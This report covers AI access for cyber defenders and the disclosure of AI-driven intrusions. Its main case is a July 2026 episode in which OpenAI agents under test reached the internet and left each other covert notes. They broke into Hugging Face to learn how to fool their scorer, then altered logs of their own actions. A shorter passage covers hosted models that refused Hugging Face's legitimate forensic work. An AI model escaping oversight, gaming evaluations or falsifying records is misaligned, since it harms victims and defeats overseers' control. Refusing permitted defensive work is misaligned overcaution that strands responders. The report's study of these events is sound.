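# Access to frontier AI for cyber defenders, and the disclosure of AI-driven intrusions

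## What cyber-capable AI does and who defends against it

Cyber-capable AI can do much of a computer security specialist's work. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can read large bodies of code, find mistakes that would let an intruder in, and write fixes. They can also help intruders. This has led to disputes over which defenders should have access to the strongest models, and on what terms. There are also disputes over who must disclose a break-in by an AI system, to whom, and how soon.

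### What a model does in security work

All software contains mistakes, and those that an attacker could use are called vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Defenders try to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can use them, and to notice quickly when someone gets in anyway. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the British government's AI Security Institute expects AI to help harden systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate the response.

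*When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a hardening trial in which teams from nine public bodies spent a month using frontier models to scan government code that was already public. The scans produced 407 findings, some of them critical, for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. The fees exclude the wages of the people who checked the results, and other protections already covered some of the flaws. The teams fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

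One team chained six AI agents, which are models set up to act over many steps with tools such as a command line. Each agent checked the output of the one before, and a person then reviewed every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first and gave their output to a model as a list of leads. The models could follow a flaw from one service into the next, which conventional scanners cannot do.

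After finding a suspicious line of code, a defender has to check whether the flaw matters, because many do not. A missing check may sit behind a second check that works. In the British trial, an agent downgraded one finding after it came across a backup mechanism. The most convincing test is to break in through the flaw on a system the tester has permission to use, and this is when a defender's work looks most like an attacker's.

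AI agents both discovered and patched zero-days in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, according to *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025). Someone still has to review and install a drafted patch, and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them.

The remaining jobs begin once an attack is under way. Large organisations collect more security alerts than their staff can read, so a model can pick out the ones that are likely break-ins. Afterwards, it can reconstruct the order of events from the logs, which record who did what and when. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data, used AI for both tasks during an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the log analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

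### The same question from a maintainer and a thief

Suppose an online shop has a page that shows customers their past orders. Somebody asks a model whether the page's code checks that the person requesting an order is the person who placed it. The model finds that it does not. If the person asking maintains the shop's code, they can add the check by that afternoon, but a thief could use the same finding to read other people's orders.

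This analysis is dual use because it serves both protection and attack. The code, the question and the answer are the same in both cases, which differ only in who is asking, whether they have permission, and what they do next. The model may have no reliable evidence on any of these. If the shop runs on open-source code, even having the code is not evidence of who someone is or whether they have permission, since anybody may read it.

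The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI companies, argues in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the capability that helps an attacker exploit a weakness also lets a defender patch it before the attack. Much therefore depends on whether defenders have a head start, a period in which they have a capability that attackers do not yet have. Defenders do not always get one. In May 2026, according to The Next Web's *The AI models finding 10,000 vulnerabilities*, Google's threat researchers confirmed the first known case of criminals using an AI model to find a zero-day and exploit it before any defender knew of it.

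Some security tasks are more ambiguous than others, and AI companies apply different rules to them. Under the October 2026 rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, anyone may use the company's generally available models to review code, patch known problems and sort alerts. Users may need vetting for work such as proving that a flaw is exploitable, or penetration testing, in which a system's owner authorises somebody to try to break in. Extortion and the mass destruction of data are prohibited for everyone, including vetted users.

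Anthropic lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Fable 5.1, according to the model's *System Card* (September 2026). This is looser than its rule for Fable 5, released in June, and it means attackers can use the newer model this way too. One can argue that maintainers probably ask such questions far more often than attackers do, and that knowing of a flaw is still some way short of a break-in. But that argument depends partly on how often each group asks, and nobody has published those figures.

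### Safeguards

Two main kinds of safeguard are used to stop a model from helping attackers. The first is trained refusal. Developers show the model examples of good behaviour, such as explaining how a type of attack works while declining to write one, and then reward it for answering that way. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this method changes the model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying ability intact. Further training can remove the refusals, and users can get around them with specially written prompts, called jailbreaks.

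The second kind is the classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers. Some classifiers are language models themselves, while others are much lighter detectors that read the main model's internal activity as it works. When a classifier fires, the provider can block the answer or pass the request to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 passed requests to a weaker model, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. That average covers all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security, so the rate was surely higher for people who ask about it all day.

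Classifiers also have trouble telling the maintainer from the thief, so a stricter one stops more attackers but more defenders too. A patient attacker can break a job into pieces that each look innocent. OpenAI concedes in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) that no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse without severely impairing defensive work.

A model's safeguards can be changed without changing its ability, so a company can sell one model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's top-range models, Fable and Mythos, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones and goes to approved organisations. Much of the argument over who gets the "strongest" model is therefore about who gets fewer refusals. Companies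 decide this through trusted access schemes, which give vetted users stronger models or looser safeguards than the public gets.

### Hosted and open-weight models

How much a provider can see or stop depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet. The provider can read those requests, subject to its privacy terms, and knows which account sent them. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists most of the responses available to a provider that suspects abuse: warning the user, slowing the account down, suspending it, or closing it. Monitoring over time can also pick up a pattern that no single request would reveal.

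A provider can change the safeguards after release, too. In June 2026, a jailbreak prompted US export controls that abruptly took Fable 5 offline. The model came back with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The export controls disadvantaged defenders. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity*, pointed out during the shutdown that the authorities had restricted a tool built to help with advanced security work.

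The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The developer cannot see what those users ask the model or cut off their access. Users can also train the model to stop refusing requests and share the modified version. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 that were labelled as having their safeguards removed. The platform took down one that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks, but a takedown does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

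The developer's main chance to limit misuse therefore comes before release, for instance by removing dangerous knowledge from the model. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described such methods as still largely experimental. The privacy that shields attackers also helps defenders. A hospital that investigates a break-in with a model on its own machines does not send patient records or stolen passwords to an outside company.

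### Disclosing a flaw and disclosing an intrusion

People use "disclosure" for two acts, and the arguments about when to do each are nearly opposite. Vulnerability disclosure means telling someone that software has a flaw, whether or not anyone has used it. Incident disclosure means telling affected parties, authorities or the public that an intrusion has happened.

Software flaws have a settled custom for disclosure, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases for decades, describes the steps in *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the organisation that makes or maintains the software. The vendor confirms that the flaw is real, ranks it against its other problems and prepares a fix. The public learns of the flaw only after that, and the organisations that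 run the software install the fix. If the vendor does not answer, or if many vendors share the flaw, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in. The finder and the vendor negotiate the publication date, whereas in an older variant, which CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* lists as "responsible" disclosure, the finder sets a deadline that the vendor has to meet.

Flaws are kept secret at first because a public notice without a remedy would help attackers find them and give users no way to respond. The danger continues after a fix is released, since every machine stays exposed until its operator installs the update. But secrecy is also risky, because a leak becomes more likely as more people learn of the flaw and as they wait longer. CERT/CC also reminds finders that if one person can find a flaw, somebody else can too. AI makes independent discovery a more pressing concern, because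 two strangers who give the same code to the same model may well get the same answer. Once attackers are already using a flaw, the usual advice is to publish sooner.

*Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) adopts security specialists' definition of an incident as an event that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. The word "potentially" means the definition can include a near miss, in which controls failed but no outside party is known to have been harmed. After an intrusion, the first people who need to hear are those whose data or passwords the intruder may have taken. Authorities and other possible targets come next, and they need to know when it happened, what the intruder reached and what traces to look for.

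Disclosing an intrusion early helps because the same intruder may be inside other networks whose owners haven't noticed. It also gives customers a chance to change stolen passwords before the thief uses them. But victims may have reason to wait a while, because the first account is often wrong and an announcement can alert an intruder they haven't yet locked out. Disclosing the intrusion can also conflict with keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed, if the intruder used that flaw to get in. The victim can then warn others about the break-in and tell them what to check, while giving the details of the flaw only to the vendor.

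### Who can see what

No single party sees the whole of an AI-driven intrusion. The term means unauthorised access in which an AI agent carries out most of the steps, whether or not a person intended the intrusion.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Requests, answers and accounts on the models they host | Whether a user has permission to test a target; what happened on a victim's machines; any use of downloaded weights |
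| Software vendors | Their own source code and the flaw reports that reach them | Attacks on customers who do not report them |
| Maintainers of open-source projects | How the code should work, and every change that someone proposes to it | Who runs the code, since anyone can copy it without asking |
| Hosting platforms, such as GitHub or Hugging Face | Accounts, uploads and the jobs that run on their servers | Which model, if any, is operating an account |
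| Operators of critical services, such as power, water and banking | Activity on their own networks and the effects on their service | The inner workings of software they bought; other victims of the same intruder |
| Regulators | Reports from many organisations, side by side | Whatever nobody noticed or reported |

The roles overlap. A cloud company writes and runs its own software and hosts other people's, so it may be a vendor, an operator and a platform at once. Maintainers are often volunteers with no security staff to handle reports. Regulators depend on the information that reporting forms collect. Bieringer and colleagues examined a template from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Draft standards for reporting AI incidents build on this template. None of its 29 fields, which cover matters such as who was harmed and how, focuses on the attacker or the attacker's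 abilities.

After an intrusion by an AI agent, the victim has the log of what the agent did, while the company that hosts the model has the instructions the agent received and the answers it produced. The company may not know that a break-in took place. Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July 2026 without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

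## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face and how it was disclosed

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, and reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, also took part. Both models ran as many separate agents, each with its own task.

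Nobody told the agents to attack an outside company. Earlier attackers had used AI for single tasks such as writing phishing emails, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), but here the agents carried out the whole intrusion. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of corporate security chiefs reviewed, calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

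### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's first warnings came about six weeks before the break-in. In mid-May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store on OpenAI's research network, although OpenAI had set them up to work alone. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent doing this and found that agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. The on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents' message board again, but advised there was no need to stop the run, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report of 26 August.

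Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the software store and it went down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, and the responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the store. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted the requests agents could make to it. The store ran on JFrog's Artifactory software, and OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on 6 July. OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

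The leaders of the July response did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered, even though two groups of colleagues had already seen it. Their fixes dealt with the software, and the tests resumed with the same prototype. OpenAI has since conceded that it missed chances to respond sooner. It wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying blog post, published the same day, that they "should have".

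As far as the July responders knew, this was only a near miss. OpenAI handled the flaw through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which worked as intended but covers only the flaw itself. JFrog could repair its product, while the companies the agents might reach next had no warning that a model under test had been getting out.

On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training run used six Hugging Face access tokens they had found in public view, and created a repository on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

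### The break-in and its detection

On 27 July, Hugging Face published a detailed chronology, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). The first action it lists was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July, when the agents were still working outside Hugging Face's systems. They got in on Saturday 11 July, by far the busiest day, with 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 actions the company recovered. On Sunday they spread through several clusters (groups of linked servers) and collected passwords and keys. The last action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. These figures come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze.

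The agents gained broad access to Hugging Face's systems but took fairly little. OpenAI said they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face confirmed that they accessed five datasets, all of which held solutions to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset. The agents were also able to change Hugging Face's code, which could have spread the intrusion to everyone who uses its software. The company found no unauthorised changes and no loss of customer or partner data.

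*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the Hugging Face chronology, as saying that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. This probably limited the damage, but Hugging Face still had to clean up. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the Cloud Security Alliance post-mortem, wrote for the training institute SANS that the intruders had scattered test code that looked just like real malware, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies.

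Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the intrusion. A language model was already sorting the company's security alerts, and several of the signals it picked out, taken together, revealed the attack.

According to the July chronology, several layers of Hugging Face's defences detected signs of the attack while it was running, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, and nobody connected them in time. Lee adds that the early probes were each too weak to trigger an escalation. As a result, the agents had access for about two days, over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend staffing had been limited.

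Once the intruding agents were out, Hugging Face ran its own analysis agents over the full log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. The analysis agents put the events in order, listed the traces that would reveal the same intruder elsewhere, identified the credentials it had touched, and separated real damage from decoys.

Much of the log was misleading, including long passages of the intruding agents talking to themselves and the test code that resembled malware. The agents had also encoded their traffic, so a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the team found the rest after decoding it. The saving from days to hours is the company's estimate, not a measured comparison, but few teams could have read 17,000 events by hand within hours.

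### The refused forensic work

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the material with frontier models, using their providers' commercial services. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and hostile code, because a model has to read what the attacker did to reconstruct the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which nearly stalled the analysis. Hugging Face said the safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker.

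The notice of 16 July did not name the models, but the chronology of 27 July identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. They had "refused a large part of that work", in the words that Forlini quotes. The safeguards did not distinguish between analysing an attack and carrying one out. This is a harder form of the problem of the maintainer and the thief, because the maintainer's question about the shop's order page is harmless to read, whereas everything that Hugging Face submitted came from a real attack.

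The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on Hugging Face's own machines. GLM-5.2 decoded the intruders' hidden traffic and helped build a tool for browsing the log. Running the model locally also avoided sending the credentials in the log to an outside provider, a benefit the company had not sought.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run on their own infrastructure before an incident, both to avoid a lockout and to keep attack data and credentials in-house. The company added, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and said it was passing its experience on to the providers concerned.

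Providers have a reason to keep their safeguards strict. The journalists Soni and Singh reported that attackers in other recent breaches had tricked models into helping by pretending to do legitimate defensive work. If a provider relaxed its safeguards for anyone who claimed to be investigating a break-in, attackers could get help by making the same claim. Lee argues, however, that defenders cannot rely on asking a provider for an exception during an attack, and that only a model they have already tested is an adequate fallback.

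The episode is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct a genuine responder at the worst moment. It is weaker evidence that safeguards restrict defenders but not attackers, which people have also concluded from it. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrongly assumed that its attacker was using either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight model. The model's developer had reduced its safeguards for a test, so neither stricter nor looser rules for customers would have changed the attack.

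Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to improvise because running AI models is its business. A hospital or town council with the same problem might have lacked the hardware and staff to set up a large model during an emergency.

### From the public notice to the joint announcement

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July, three days after it had shut the agents out. It said that an autonomous AI agent system had broken in and reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it did not know which model was behind the system. It was still checking whether customer or partner data was affected and promised to contact those concerned directly. It advised all users to replace their access tokens and review their recent account activity. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

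OpenAI read the notice as a customer, and on 17 July it asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had touched any of OpenAI's data. The intruder was OpenAI's own agents, which were still active. Between 13 and 19 July, they resumed attacking OpenAI's research network and gained full administrator control of a cluster there. OpenAI did not know it had a problem for six days after Hugging Face had expelled the agents.

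On Sunday 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual use of credentials. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs but did not yet see a connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in somebody's account on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible through this exchange.

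Each company held only part of the evidence, so neither could easily have made the link alone. OpenAI would probably have written to Hugging Face on 20 July even without the public notice, because it had found the credentials. But OpenAI's staff learned from the notice that there was a known break-in to compare with their own evidence, and Hugging Face had findings ready for that comparison because it had analysed its logs quickly.

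The companies announced their findings together on 21 July, only a day after they had linked the intrusion to OpenAI's models but ten days after the agents first entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) said that its models had caused the intrusion, that it was publishing preliminary findings to help defenders, and that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access scheme.

### Who else was affected or told

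After reporting to JFrog on 6 July, OpenAI learned through its investigation that the agents had found more flaws in Artifactory, including a zero-day they had used to reach the internet. OpenAI reported these as well and helped JFrog test the patches.

The agents also used accounts on other companies' services, with login details already exposed on the internet. On 28 July, OpenAI reported four such accounts on four services. The agents used one to relay the attack and another to store data, and only read from the other two. They had accessed a few more accounts during other tests. OpenAI did not name the services but said it would notify their owners directly. It did not expressly promise to notify the account holders, who may have depended on the services to tell them.

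One company, Modal, was named anyway. It rents out computing power for AI work, and it confirmed that the agents had been active on its platform. The agents had taken over an application that a Modal customer had left open to the public and used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. They did not compromise Modal's own systems.

Much less is public about what the authorities knew. Hugging Face did not say which law enforcement agencies it had told, or when. Reuters reported that the FBI was among them, and the FBI declined to comment when Forlini asked.

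### Corrections

Both companies published while they were still investigating, and parts of the first accounts did not hold up.

| Earlier account | Later account |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 21 July: a "combination" of models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model" | OpenAI, 28 July: the second was an internal prototype that it never intended to release. OpenAI, 26 August: only these two took part in the Hugging Face intrusion |
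| OpenAI, 21 July: no mention of other companies' customers | OpenAI, 28 July: the agents also used four accounts on four other services |
| Hugging Face, 27 July: wording that could suggest a break-in at Modal | Hugging Face, 29 July: Modal's infrastructure was intact, and the weak point was a customer's application |
| OpenAI, at a security conference on 5 August: first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July | OpenAI, 26 August: first contact on 17 July |
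| OpenAI, 21 July: the models wanted the test's solutions | METR and Redwood Research, 26 August: the agents could already produce the answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked |

Most of these changes are small and should not discourage companies from publishing early, but one omission matters more. In the joint announcement, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true, given the alert of 19 July, but readers in July could not have known that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's notice, or that OpenAI had dealt with a related incident on 5 July and let the tests resume. OpenAI disclosed the 5 July incident at the conference in early August, and did not disclose the late-May and June warnings in full until 26 August.

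### The reports of 26 August

OpenAI published its 37-page technical report on the same day as a 91-page outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the reviewers work for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning and were mostly from 7 to 13 July.

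They found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged about 70,000 messages and that 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hundreds joined within hours after one agent found a way in and shared it. Some refused and wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical.

The reviewers also corrected the account of the agents' motive. An ExploitGym task ends when the agent produces a hidden piece of text that proves its success. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce this text for any task without solving it. But they expected the automatic scorer to notice that they had cheated, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI confirmed that its version of the scorer did not make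 the check that the agents were trying to get around, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

The agents spent part of their effort altering the records of their own actions, again to get past the scorer. This makes a developer's transcripts less reliable for investigating such an incident, though the two companies' accounts of this one broadly agree.

In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends separating what the models did, what the systems around them permitted, and what Hugging Face confirmed. The evidence for each differs in quality. Outsiders have read the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face documented the damage from its own logs. The account of what OpenAI's staff saw and whom they told comes from OpenAI. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the METR and Redwood review covered the agents' behaviour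 and did not try to establish why the warnings of May and June led to no action. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing that question. Forlini noted that OpenAI also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

OpenAI gives one concrete reason for its late discovery. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight from this incident. An alert also would not have been enough by itself, since on-call staff received one on 27 June and let the run continue. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that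 the alarm is false.

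## The case for a small vetted group first

In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic decided not to release its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting flaws. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations for defensive work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

### The argument

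The case starts with what Mythos Preview can do. Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find a flaw overnight and by morning had a working exploit, the code that turns a flaw into an attack. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this. The skill came with general improvements in coding, which also made the model better at writing patches.

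The case for starting with a small vetted group also rests on timing, because an attacker can use a flaw the day they find it, while a defender has to confirm it, write a fix and get everyone to install it. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the long run. They compare the model to fuzzers, tools that feed a program random input until it crashes. People once feared fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they are now a standard part of defence. Carlini and colleagues still think attackers could gain first "if frontier labs aren't careful about how they release these models".

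Relatively few organisations maintain the software that everyone else runs. When a browser maker fixes a flaw, everyone who uses the browser benefits, whether or not they have access to Mythos. For most of the partners that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop people misusing such a model. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it expected rivals to catch up in 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release their models without safeguards. If that is right, keeping the model from everyone would waste the head start, and releasing it to everyone would give attackers a powerful tool while most of the flaws were still unfixed.

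This argument supports giving a small group access first, but it gets weaker as others catch up, and it gives no reason to keep the group small permanently. Anthropic does not claim otherwise. In June, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

### How Project Glasswing worked

The launch partners included the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip and network suppliers Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, and the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, were also partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and could scan their own code and open-source projects.

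Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short chunks of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation for open-source security. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, the Linux Foundation's chief executive, Zemlin (2026), argued that advanced security had been a luxury for organisations with large budgets, and that maintainers would adopt these tools widely only if they were free.

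By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities they rated high or critical. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Fixes came much more slowly in open-source projects, where maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported.

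On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was extending access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included providers of power, water, healthcare and communications, and many makers of software that other organisations depend on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first, because an attacker who broke into a poorly protected partner would get access to the model too. The announcement did not list the requirements, but the current terms for the tier that Glasswing members have since joined give a good idea of them. An organisation must attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls the devices its staff work on, restricts outgoing network traffic and runs background checks.

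Access also depended on the US government. The June export controls that took Fable 5 offline also covered Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. The security news site Red Hot Cyber reported that Anthropic suspended both models for all Glasswing partners on 12 June. Anthropic then restored Mythos 5 in phases, starting with critical sectors such as energy and healthcare, Baran reported for Cyber Security News.

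### From 50 organisations to individual applicants

Anthropic had begun to widen access just before the suspension. In June it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, to the public, but the model blocked dual-use security work. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative.

The larger change came on 6 October, when Anthropic reorganised its Cyber Verification Program into three access tiers. Until then, the programme had loosened safeguards only on the company's less capable Opus and Sonnet models. Every tier now includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. These were Anthropic's terms in early December:

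| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking whether flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
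| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

An independent researcher with a paid account and a passport can apply to use Mythos for defensive work, six months after Anthropic limited it to about 50 organisations. Anthropic retains the data of everyone in the programme by default to look for misuse.

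Glasswing members moved into Specialized Access and do not need new approval for current models. A newcomer has to show that it is authorized to test critical systems and which tasks it cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough. Early members have therefore kept an advantage, though perhaps a small one, since Anthropic says most operators of critical infrastructure need only Defense Access.

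### What indirect access protects and what it withholds

Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests patches. It launched in spring 2026 with models that were already public, and customers used one of them to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks. Since August, its scans have run on Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

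A customer on a business plan picks a codebase to scan. For each flaw it finds, the product returns the type, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix, which a person must approve. The customer never gives Mythos 5 an instruction. Anthropic reasons that the greatest risk arises when a malicious user can steer the model, and that someone who receives only a patch or an alert has much less to misuse.

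This mainly makes it harder to turn a flaw into a working attack. It does less to keep the flaw itself secret, since a thief who got the report on the online shop's order page would still know where to look. Anthropic intends the scans for code that the customer owns, but ownership is presumably hard to check for open-source code.

The customer gives up flexibility in return. Anyone who wants to question a finding or work on the fix interactively has to use whichever other models their organisation can access. They also cannot give the model tasks that the product's designers did not plan for. Hugging Face, for example, needed to reconstruct an attack from its logs, and a code scanner would not have helped. Anthropic is working with security companies to put Mythos 5 inside other tools, including ones for incident response, which could fill some of the gaps. As of December, Anthropic was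 accepting applications for tools that give customers no direct access to the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund on the same day as the Mythos 5 scans. The fund offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers. It supports patching in widely used projects, automation that other projects can copy, and redesigns that would rule out whole classes of attack. The first grants are for a few large pilots. The credits pay for model use but not for volunteers' time, which is a limitation if the main constraint is now a shortage of people.

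### The evidence in April and since

The best outside evidence at the launch came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

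The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Glasswing's choice of partners does not fit this result well, because the test showed the clearest danger to small businesses with poor security, and Glasswing could help them only indirectly, by fixing software they use.

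In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the company network simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's expert exercises, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

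Restricting Mythos Preview would have achieved little if the public could already use an equally capable model, and the security expert Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. However, OpenAI limited the version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards to defenders it had vetted, and the two models may have been less equal than they looked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the apparent tie to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. It estimated that the version partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber benchmarks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Those benchmarks mostly measure exploit-building.

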